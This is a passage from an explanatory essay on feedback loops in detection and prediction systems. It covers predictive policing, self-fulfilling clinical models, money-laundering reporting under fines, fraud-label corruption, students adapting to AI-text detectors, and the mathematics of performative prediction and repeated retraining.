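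If crime rates differ, even slightly, the urn does worse. Whenever the officer adds a ball, the chance that it is red is

$$\frac{n_A \lambda_A}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

where *n* is the number of balls of each colour. The balls behave like money in two savings accounts, one paying 10 per cent and the other 11. Ensign and colleagues prove that with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the share of patrols going to the second area tends to 100 per cent. A fair division would give it about 52 per cent.

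That describes the limit, which takes a very long time to approach when the rates are this close. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the savings-account arithmetic shows that it would take roughly a hundred billion recorded crimes for B to outnumber A by ten to one. The drift is much faster when the gap is wider, or when old records expire and leave less history to hold the estimate in place. In a simulation based on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after every round. Within 1,000 simulated days, nearly all patrols were going to the area that had 56.7 per cent of the two areas' estimated crime.

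Crime rates in this model are fixed and nobody tries to evade the police, so the feedback loop comes entirely from where the officer looks. A detector can therefore end up in stasis without an adversary. Adding an adversary doesn't always make the stasis worse. If criminals leave the heavily patrolled area for the neglected one, the officer finds crime more often on the rare visits there, and the urn slowly shifts back. The insurer's model has no such correction, because the insurer never looks at type B.

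The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is simple. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the crime only if that ball has the other colour. The chance of adding a ball on a given day is then

$$\text{red: } \frac{n_A}{N}\,\lambda_A\,\frac{n_B}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{black: } \frac{n_B}{N}\,\lambda_B\,\frac{n_A}{N}$$

where *N* is the total number of balls. The two fractions are the same on both sides, so the urn gains colours in proportion to the true crime rates. Say that both areas have a crime rate of 10 per cent and the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B. The officer finds about nine crimes in A and one in B, keeps a tenth of the nine and nine tenths of the one, and so records 0.9 on each side. When the researchers filtered PredPol's input in a similar way, its predictions fluctuated around the right ratio, though with a lot of noise.

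This correction is a self-model only in a thin sense. It describes how the system's own decisions select its data, but not how people react. The operator needs only a log of how likely each area was to get a visit, and that is enough to correct this loop as long as every area does get visits. In the urn model, the officer's destination is partly random. A force that always patrols the top twenty squares gives all the others a probability of zero, so the correction has no data from those squares to adjust, just as reweighting had none for type B fraud.

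### Crimes that the public reports

*Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) puts the share of crime reports that come from victims or witnesses at around 80 per cent, against about 6 per cent from police at the scene. A burglary victim calls the police whether or not a program had sent a patrol to the street, so these reports, like cardholders' complaints, provide information from places where no officer was looking.

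Ensign and colleagues added such reports to the urn and found that they weaken the loop without removing it. The remaining error is modest under their formula. If reports and police discoveries have equal weight and both follow the true crime rates, the busier of the two Oakland areas gets about 60 per cent of patrols when it should get 56.7. With crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the error is only about one percentage point. But their simulation of PredPol seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with a large number of reports.

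*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) makes this reply to Lum and Isaac directly and supports it with a field trial. (Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol.) Each day, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a map of twenty small areas to patrol. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a human analyst. The algorithm used records of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, but so many more crimes occurred there that arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

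That doubling would be alarming in a system that learned from arrests, but this one learned from victims' reports, so the extra arrests could not feed directly into its forecasts. The trial is weaker evidence on whether a loop can build up over time. Each division switched between the two kinds of map at random from day to day, so any slow distortion of its crime records would have affected both kinds of day and largely cancelled out of the comparison. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this type of system, and write that "pessimism may be warranted" if the data are instead arrests or crimes that police have discretion to pursue.

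The reply also depends on how evenly crimes are reported. Isaac cites a study of US victim surveys from 1973 to 2005 in which victims had reported only 40 per cent of non-lethal violent incidents and 32 per cent of property crimes. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) reviews research finding that people's willingness to report varies with their trust in the police. If it also varies with how many police are around, reports are not fully independent of patrols. Isaac mentions an estimate by Levitt that 10 per cent more officers per head raises the reporting of household thefts by about 1.5 per cent. An effect that small wouldn't restore a runaway loop by itself. The bigger limitation is that drug sales and smuggling are seldom reported, and these are the cases in which a force most depends on its own searches.

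### Predictions that pass their own checks

In the cases so far, the model's mistakes stayed hidden because nobody recorded them. A mistake can also stay hidden because acting on the model's prediction made the prediction come true, and then even complete and accurate records will support the model.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example from cancer care. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest, and it builds a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, which means that the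 hospital now withholds it from the patients it was helping.

In an invented example, 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive for six months. Under the new policy, the fast group goes untreated and only 20 of them survive, while the slow group still has 60 survivors because radiotherapy does nothing for them. The usual measure of how well a model separates outcomes is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model looks better even though 20 more patients have died.

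Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it. In a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, they prove that this always happens when doctors treat only patients with a good outlook and the treatment harms no group, however accurate the model was at the start. AUC can also fall when a model is useful. If doctors use a model to find people at high risk of a heart attack and then prevent the attacks, its predictions look wrong, and a hospital that judged it by AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. A rise or fall in AUC can therefore mean either benefit or harm, depending on the earlier policy and on whom the doctors chose to treat.

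A different check, calibration, would have revealed the problem in the radiotherapy case. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40 per cent chance of survival, 40 per cent survive. Here only 20 per cent of the fast group did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed any outcomes, because it either left treatment as it was or changed it only where treatment had no effect. Loss of calibration can therefore be a sign that a model has changed outcomes, but engineers routinely respond to it by retraining. A model retrained on the new records would predict 20 per cent survival for fast tumours, which is now correct. The hospital would go on withholding radiotherapy from those patients, and the new model would pass both checks.

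*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how such a rule can stay in use after the facts behind it have changed. In its example, a hospital refuses ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the lungs, to patients with less than a 10 per cent predicted chance of survival. Suppose this excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant. If the technology later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records won't show it, because none of them receive the treatment. Patients will die because they were refused ECMO, and their deaths will seem to confirm the prediction.

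### Blue hair and prison

*Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2023) argues that the scores American courts use to predict reoffending are vulnerable to the same problem. A high score can lead to a prison sentence, and prison can make a person more likely to reoffend, for instance through lost jobs, broken family ties and contact with other criminals. If someone who would have stayed out of trouble on probation reoffends after prison, the score counts as a correct prediction.

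For the first step, Khosrowi and van Basshuysen point to the case of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, where the judge cited a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool, as one reason for ruling out probation. For the second, they cite studies that compare similar offenders who did and did not go to prison. These comparisons can mislead if judges saw something in the people they imprisoned that the researchers could not. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen offer a possible mechanism and don't claim to have identified a real defendant to whom this happened. They add that a judge's private hunch about a defendant could have the same effect without an algorithm.

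Ordinary validation would miss a feedback loop in which a tool helps produce the pattern it predicts. Suppose hair colour has nothing to do with crime, but courts have tended to imprison people with blue hair. Suppose also that 30 per cent of offenders reoffend after probation and 50 per cent after prison, whatever their hair colour. If courts imprison 80 per cent of blue-haired offenders and 20 per cent of the rest, then 46 per cent of the blue-haired group will reoffend, compared with 34 per cent of the others. A developer who tests hair colour on these records will find that it predicts reoffending and may build it into a tool. The tool will then help send more blue-haired people to prison, and the next set of records will show the same correlation.

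Comparing people who received the same sentence exposes the error, because the difference between hair colours then disappears. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen want such tools to give a separate prediction for each possible sentence, so that a judge can see how much of a defendant's risk would come from prison itself. They know of no tool that does this. Building one would require records of both prison and probation for every kind of defendant. If courts had imprisoned everyone with blue hair, the records would not show how such people behave on probation.

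## How adaptation spoils the signals and the labels

Corruption affects the records themselves, both the features and the labels. The insurer's records, by contrast, were incomplete but accurate. A forged receipt still pointed to fraud, and every claim recorded as fraudulent was fraudulent. Honest people add to the corruption when they change their behaviour to avoid false suspicion, because the detector's model of normal behaviour then also goes out of date.

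### When a good clue stops working

Suppose a customs service handles 10,000 parcels a week, and 100 of them contain contraband. The service notices that smugglers usually pay the postage in cash, so it starts opening parcels whose senders paid cash. Most smugglers then switch to cards, while honest senders keep paying as they did before.

| | Contraband, before | Legal, before | Contraband, after | Legal, after |
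|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in cash | 80 | 900 | 10 | 900 |
| Paid by card | 20 | 9,000 | 90 | 9,000 |

Before the switch, 8.2 per cent of cash parcels contained contraband, compared with 0.2 per cent of card parcels. Afterwards, the rates were 1.1 and 1.0 per cent, about what officers would find by opening parcels at random. The correlation between cash and contraband fell from 0.24 to 0.003. Every entry in the old records was accurate, but a model trained on them no longer helps officers choose which parcels to open.

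This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes four versions of the law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. In the regressional version, the measure only partly tracks the goal, as when a basketball team picks players by height alone. In the extremal version, the measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. In the causal version, raising the measure does not advance the goal, as with the unread books. In the adversarial version, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, adversaries try to game the chosen measure.

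The regressional, extremal and causal versions of Goodhart's law can arise without an opponent. The adversarial version differs because a clue's usefulness to the detector gives people a reason to destroy it. The more weight a detector puts on cash payment, the more a smuggler gains by paying with a card. Clues that are hard to remove last longer because, as strategic classification describes, people change their behavior when the benefit outweighs the effort or expense.

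Following a spoiled clue can also be worse than having no clue. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak if pushing a measure too far does nothing for the true goal, and strong if it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, with harm more likely if the gap is occasionally enormous. The customs service could end up in a similar position, though the theorem is not about smuggling. If all 100 smugglers switched to cards, officers who opened only cash parcels would find nothing, and would do better by choosing parcels at random.

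American banks must report any cash transaction over $10,000, and money launderers responded by breaking large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the United States added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files on anything it considers suspicious. The rules deliberately leave "suspicious" vague so that launderers cannot plan around them. This protects the signal, but the label now depends on the judgement of banks, which can face heavy fines for missing something.

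### Banks that report everything

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how those fines affect what banks report. A bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. If it pays for monitoring, it gets a high or low signal that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report, at a small cost. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not the signal, and uses the bank's decision to choose how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if investigators prove laundering that the bank did not report, but never for reporting an honest customer.

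A bank that sees a low signal will therefore still file a report if

$$F \cdot I_0 \cdot P(\text{laundering} \mid \text{low signal}) > c$$

where *F* is the fine, *I*₀ is the chance that the government uncovers laundering in an unreported transfer, and *c* is the cost of filing.

Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and has a signal that is right 90 per cent of the time. The signal is high for 90 laundered transfers and 990 honest ones, so one in 12 high-signal transfers is laundering. It is low for 10 laundered transfers and 8,910 honest ones, so one in 892 low-signal transfers is laundering. Suppose also that filing a report costs the bank 50 euros and that the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering. If the fine is 100,000 euros, not reporting a low-signal transfer costs the bank about 11 euros on average, so it reports only the high-signal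 ones. If the fine is a million euros, the average cost rises to about 112 euros, so the bank reports all 10,000 transfers. The share of laundering among its reports then drops from one in 12 to one in 100, the same as among all transfers, so the reports no longer help the government identify laundering.

In the model, raising fines from zero first increases the number of successful prosecutions, and raising them too far brings the number back down to where it started. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because banks are paying for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody. Takáts also concludes that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because the government investigates those harder anyway, which already makes a fine more likely. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry as a whole.

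The model predicts that excessive fines will produce more reports and fewer prosecutions. American figures roughly fit this prediction. Fines by FinCEN, the agency that collects the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering were stable.

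These are only a few national totals, and prosecutions also depend on budgets and priorities, which changed after the attacks of September 2001. FinCEN's own warning in 2005 is more telling. The agency feared that banks increasingly saw filing more reports as the way to stay out of trouble, whether or not the conduct they reported was suspicious.

Evidence from Europe is mixed. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that reports increased and their quality fell in most of the countries it compared, but that the Netherlands had fewer reports and better ones. It attributes the difference to legal institutions and legal culture. Two studies of Italy seem to disagree. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) used data from 2009 to 2012, just after Italy had asked banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. It concludes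 that false reports probably increased, and infers from its theoretical model that banks missed less laundering.

Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that they did not. Inspected banks later filed more reports, both high-quality and poor, mainly where the inspection had led to some action against the bank. This is the better evidence on the effect of pressure from regulators because it has a comparison group. The result can still fit Takáts's model, in which more pressure improves reporting up to a point, because Italian banks may not have reached that point. False alarms may also have risen, since a bank that lowers its threshold for reporting will usually catch more launderers and report more honest customers.

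Such reports are hard to train a detector on because "suspicious" means different things at different times. Michelson adds that a lawyer offering free help could ask immigrants the same question as the US deportation agency's survey, word for word, and get entirely different answers. Similarly, a report that a bank files when fines are small may mean that the bank saw something odd, while one filed when fines are large may mean only that the bank was nervous. If engineers pool reports from both periods, the model will treat them as the same label.

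### False complaints and recycled refusals

People can also spoil labels deliberately. When a system learns from complaints, reviews or user reports, rivals, people with a grudge and the targets themselves can all add to its training data. Because fraud is rare, a few false labels can do a lot of damage, as with the list of terrorist suspects. An operator can limit the damage by investigating a sample of complaints and giving less weight to sources that prove unreliable.

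Labels can go wrong even if everyone is honest, because of how operators label cases they have already decided. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. When a bank refuses to open an account because a model flags the application as fraudulent, it never finds out whether the model was right. According to Pombal and colleagues, operators commonly count such refusals as fraud when training the next model. The insurer made the opposite mistake when it counted uninvestigated claims as honest.

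They used more than 500,000 online applications to a large bank over eight months, about 1 per cent of them fraudulent. They trained a model on three months of applications, used the fourth month to set a threshold that would flag 5 per cent of honest applicants, and tested it on the fifth. Then they moved forward a month and repeated the process, for four rounds in all. From the second round on, they counted as fraud every application earlier models had flagged, along with the frauds those models had missed.

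The false-positive rate would have stayed at about 5 per cent in the bank's own records, but the rate for older applicants, measured against the true labels, rose from 8 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent in the last. Each honest person the model rejected was labelled a fraudster in the training data, so the next model rejected more people like them. The gap between young and old still tended to widen when each age group had its own threshold. Discarding old training data seemed to bring the bank's estimate closer to the truth, but it widened the gap between the groups. The harm would presumably be smaller if analysts checked some of the refusals before the bank used them as labels.

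### Writers who fear a false flag

Honest people respond to detectors too, especially if they believe the detectors make mistakes. Software that claims to recognise AI-written text is a clear recent example. Many schools and universities use it to look for cheating, and a false flag can lead to a disciplinary case.

Writers have reason to fear false flags. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of these detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers of English, each in two versions, before and after correction by a native-speaking editor. False-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across detectors, though a rate of 0 is useful only if the detector also catches AI text. The corrections made a text look more like AI to some detectors and less like AI to others, so a writer who doesn't know which detector a university uses cannot know which way to adjust.

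*Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) cites an earlier study in which detectors flagged more than 60 per cent of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but fewer than 10 per cent of those by native speakers. CUNY Graduate Center's *Reflective Practice* cites a calculation that even with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, detectors would wrongly flag 223,500 essays by first-year college students in a year.

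Evidence about how students react is thinner. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for Studiosity, a student-support company, which found that three-quarters of British students who use AI feel stressed about false flags. The figure excludes students who don't use AI, and some of those it covers may also worry about being flagged correctly. *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans*, by the technology journalist Skye Jacobs, describes strong writers who tone down their style and students who start using AI tools because they are afraid of being accused of using them. If that is common, detectors are causing some of the AI use they are meant to catch. To Vima's *Students are humanizing their writing by putting it through AI* describes a student in New York who runs every paper through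 detectors before handing it in. Her professor used a different detector, which flagged a sentence she says she wrote herself.

These reports show that some students change how they write, but not how many do or by how much. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, tried to measure how a warning about detection affects writing. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot's help, and 12 of them saw a notice that a detector would analyse their text. The notice had no measurable effect on the writing. In both groups, most of the text came word for word from the chatbot. When 251 judges compared pairs of texts and chose the one they thought a human had written, they picked the warned writer's 54 per cent of the time.

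Tabach's test of whether that 54 per cent could be chance treats all 1,999 judgements as independent, but they concern only 41 texts, so one or two distinctive writers could account for the result. The writers also faced no penalty, so they had much less reason to rewrite a paragraph than a student who risks a disciplinary hearing. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

These changes affect the detector as well as the students. A classifier needs examples of both honest and guilty cases, and essays from before detectors existed will become a poor guide to human writing if enough people write with detectors in mind.

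### How quickly detectors go stale

Malware classifiers, which try to recognise harmful software, provide the most systematic measurements of decay. Until the late 2010s, published tests often made them look better than they were. Researchers would split a mix of old and new programs at random, so classifiers trained on programs newer than some of those in the test. In 2019, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues introduced TESSERACT, a testing method that requires all training programs to be older than the test programs and the test to include a realistic share of malware. They applied it to three Android malware classifiers, using 129,000 apps spanning three years, and found that earlier results had been too optimistic.

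Chen, Ding and Wagner measured the decline again in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023). They used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. A classifier trained on one year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. They attribute the fall to changes in both malware and harmless apps, so evasion by malware writers explains at most part of it.

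Comparable public figures for fraud are hard to find, but Pombal and colleagues simulated the effect in a second experiment on the same bank applications. They divided the applicants into two artificial groups and added two artificial features that made fraud in one group easy to spot. But in the test data the features carried no information, as if that group's fraudsters had learned to hide the signs. They trained 50 models under these conditions and compared the results with two other cases, one in which the fraudsters did not adapt and one in which the two features had never existed.

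The models that looked best before the fraudsters adapted were neither the best nor the fairest afterwards. They did worse than models that had never had the extra features, because they had relied so heavily on the two easy clues that they had not learned some of the weaker patterns in the other data, which still worked. Adaptation can therefore leave an operator worse off than if the model had never used the spoiled clue. However, the researchers decided in advance how the fraudsters would adapt, so the experiment gives no estimate of how quickly real fraudsters adapt.

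### Telling adaptation from drift

A detector can lose accuracy because people react to it or because the world changes for unrelated reasons, which engineers call drift. New phones change what ordinary apps do, and a recession changes who falls behind on loan payments. People can also make a model's predictions wrong by acting on them, even if no one is trying to fool it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road, which then fills with drivers who follow the recommendation.

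How an operator should respond to falling accuracy depends on the cause. Training on newer data usually helps with ordinary drift and won't provoke further change, but if targets are adapting, they can adapt to each new model too.

The history of the word "delve" shows how hard it can be to tell whether a sign of AI writing has faded because writers adapted or because the model changed. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, "delve", "intricate" and a few other words became much more common in scientific papers, and researchers named them as signs of AI writing in March and April 2024. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers and found that these words began to decline almost immediately afterwards. They argue that authors had noticed and were editing the words out. Another group had suggested that GPT-4o, released in May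 2024, was responsible, but Geng and Trotta reply that its effect would have shown up later than the decline did.

Geng and Trotta also report that the use of "significant", another word that ChatGPT overused, kept rising. Their earlier paper had pointed out the word, but it attracted far fewer citations than the papers that named "intricate". We would expect this pattern if authors were avoiding words they had heard about. It could also have arisen because "significant" was already common in scientific writing and so unlikely to arouse suspicion.

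*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise and fall in marker words in the full text of 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. The words peaked around 2024, but their later decline does not by itself show whether authors or AI models had changed. The study's data begin in 1982 and show that CHI papers had started to use longer words before their authors could have used chatbots. A study that started in 2022 might have wrongly attributed the whole trend to chatbots.

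*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) allows that authors may replace words such as "delve", or that the models may avoid them in academic writing. Researchers could test these possibilities by giving old and new models the same texts to revise. If the new models use "delve" much less, the word could become less common in papers without authors replacing it.

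The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research by Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT favours have become more common in conversational podcasts and academic talks. People seem to have picked up these words, which makes them weaker evidence of AI writing even when nobody is trying to hide AI use.

The timing of a change is useful evidence of adaptation but seldom enough. Evidence is stronger when the change has a pattern that only the detector could explain. Colombia's poverty scores, for example, clustered exactly at the cutoff of 47, which a recession would not have caused. It also helps to check whether honest cases changed in the same way, since ordinary drift often affects everyone, while honest people have less reason to react to a detector.

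An operator can estimate how much of a clue's decline is due to adaptation rather than drift by recording a second clue that it never acts on. Suppose a bank has two clues that each identify 80 per cent of frauds, and it blocks payments using only one. After six months, the clue in use identifies 50 per cent of frauds and the unused clue identifies 70 per cent. If drift would have affected both equally, it accounts for 10 points of the 30-point decline in the clue in use, and adaptation accounts for the other 20. The estimate for adaptation will be too low if thieves change their whole method at once and spoil the unused clue too. The method also requires labels for cases that neither clue would have flagged. Victims' complaints provide these for card fraud but not for smuggling.

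## What happens when the model is retrained again and again

If people react to each new model, engineers have to keep retraining. This cycle sometimes stabilizes even though nobody involved can explain how the model affects people.

### A forecast that moves its own target

Suppose a police force forecasts the average number of crimes per week in one district. Without a forecast it would record 10. But the force sends out patrols according to the forecast, and each predicted crime changes the number it records by *k*. At the end of each month, the force adopts the average it has just recorded as its new forecast, so

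$$\text{next prediction} = 10 + k \times \text{last prediction}$$

The forecast is partly self-fulfilling (*k* is positive) if the patrols mainly find drug offences that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and partly self-defeating (*k* is negative) if they mainly deter burglars.

| *k* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 19.4 | settles at 20 |
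| −0.5 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 6.9 | settles at 6.67 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 | grows without limit |
| −1.2 | 10 | −2 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 15.9 | swings ever wider |

With *k* at 0.5, the forecast climbs to 20 and then exactly matches the number of crimes the force records, but half of those crimes are in the records only because of the forecast. With *k* at −0.5, a forecast of 10 prevents 5 crimes, so the next forecast is 5, which is too low. The errors then shrink from month to month.

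With *k* at −1.2, the force overcorrects by more each time. But a real crime count can't fall to −2. If it stops at zero, the force predicts 10 crimes and records none, then predicts none and records 10, and the cycle repeats forever.

The forecast that reproduces itself is 10/(1 − *k*), and each retraining multiplies the distance from it by *k*. The sign of *k* determines whether the forecast swings from side to side or moves in one direction. Only the size of *k* determines whether it settles, so a self-defeating forecast is no more certain to settle than a self-fulfilling one.

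### From one number to any model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extended this reasoning to models in general. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, a performative utterance such as "I apologize" carries out an act instead of describing one, and a performative prediction likewise changes what it predicts.

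Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let 𝒟(θ) be the data that the world produces once that model is in use. The distribution map is the rule that links each model to its data. The loss ℓ(*z*; θ) measures how wrong model θ is about case *z*. Retraining chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

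The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

There are two things an operator might want from a model in this setting, a stable point or a performative optimum:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\, \ell(z;\theta) \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{optimum}} = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

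A stable point is a model that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining returns the same model. To find the performative optimum, the operator has to evaluate each candidate model on the data that deploying it would produce, then choose the one with the lowest loss.

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Jury's best classifier, which accounts in advance for everyone's response, is the performative optimum. An operator who only keeps retraining will reach a stable point if the process converges.

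### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions. Two concern the loss, which the operator chooses, and the third concerns the people who respond to the model.

Sensitivity limits how much the data change when the model does. For any two models, the distance between their data must be at most ε times the distance between the models:

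$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

*W*₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each set of data is a heap of earth, it is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, counting both how much earth moves and how far. In the police example, raising the forecast by one crime moves the average by *k*, so ε is the absolute value of *k*.

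Strong convexity means that the loss, plotted against the model's settings, forms a bowl that curves upward by at least γ everywhere. Any set of data therefore has one best model, and the loss keeps rising as the settings move away from it. Smoothness means that the slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the data or the model.

The reason these conditions suffice is fairly simple. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε. This difference changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. Since the slope rises by at least γ for every unit of distance from the bottom of the bowl, the bottom can have moved by at most βε/γ. So if retraining turns θ into *G*(θ),

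$$\lVert G(\theta) - G(\theta') \rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert$$

If ε is smaller than γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1 and each round of retraining brings the model closer to the stable point. With a factor of 0.5, seven rounds remove 99 per cent of the initial distance. With a factor of 0.9 it takes 44 rounds, or nearly four years for a bank that retrains monthly.

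Retraining may still settle without these conditions, but Perdomo and colleagues show that if any one of them fails, there are cases where it never does. Their counterexample for too large an ε is the police forecast with 1 in place of 10. More surprisingly, if the loss isn't bowl-shaped, even a tiny response to the model can keep retraining from settling. Suppose a model's setting must lie between −1 and 1, the outcome *y* is a thousandth of the deployed model's setting, and the loss is *y* times the new model's setting. If the deployed setting is positive, so is *y*, and the loss is lowest at −1 because it has no curvature to hold the new setting near the middle. Deploying −1 makes *y* negative, so the next model goes to 1, and the setting alternates between the two forever.

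An operator can add curvature with a penalty on large settings, which engineers often use for other reasons. Suppose the police force with *k* at −1.2 minimises its squared error plus the square of the forecast. Each new forecast is then half the average it has just recorded. The penalty makes the swings die out, but the forecast settles at 3.125, half the actual number of crimes, which is 6.25.

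The theorem also assumes that the operator sees all the data a model produces. Perdomo and colleagues have a version for limited samples, but the number of cases it requires grows very quickly with the number of features. With ten features and a label, halving the tolerated error multiplies the number of cases required by about 2,000.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the conditions are easier to meet if the model influences only part of the data, because the limit on ε loosens in proportion. That should help in fraud detection, since most payments are honest and most honest customers don't react to the detector. But because fraud is so rare, an operator may give it extra weight in training, which also gives extra weight to the people who do react.

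### Simulated borrowers

To see what happens outside the theorem's limits, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that repeatedly retrains a credit-scoring model. They took 18,357 borrowers from a public data set, about 45 per cent of whom had defaulted. Borrowers could change three of their ten features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of property loans.

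After every retraining, each simulated borrower shifted these three features to get a lower risk score. Each feature shifted by ε times its weight in the model, so the features with the largest weights changed most. The borrowers' true likelihood of default stayed the same.

When borrowers responded weakly, the model settled within a few rounds, and when they responded strongly enough, it never settled. The theorem's condition was much stricter than necessary, holding at only one of the strengths tested, an ε of 0.01. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, later used the same borrowers and found that retraining also settled at strengths of 1 and 25, although some of their borrowers reacted late. They also found that the model became accurate long before it stopped changing, so a bank may not need to wait for it to settle.

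Neither simulation is evidence about how real borrowers behave, because the researchers wrote the rule for how borrowers respond. That rule is also unusually gentle. Every borrower gains a little from each small drop in the score, so everyone adjusts a little, whereas a threshold rewards only those who get below it.

### Stable but not best

In the police example, the stable forecast is also the best one because it has no error. The stable and best forecasts can differ when outcomes are uncertain. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same numbers can be applied to a bank.

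Suppose the bank has risky borrowers (*x* = 1) and safe borrowers (*x* = −1), and predicts that a borrower will default with probability 0.5 + θ*x*. If predictions had no effect, 70 per cent of the risky group and 30 per cent of the safe group would default. But the bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk, so the true probability of default is

$$0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2\,\theta x$$

An ordinary model that ignores this effect has a θ of 0.2. Retraining raises it to 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually to the stable value of 0.25. The performative optimum is 0.333.

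| θ | Predicted defaults, risky group | Actual defaults, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary) | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimum) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

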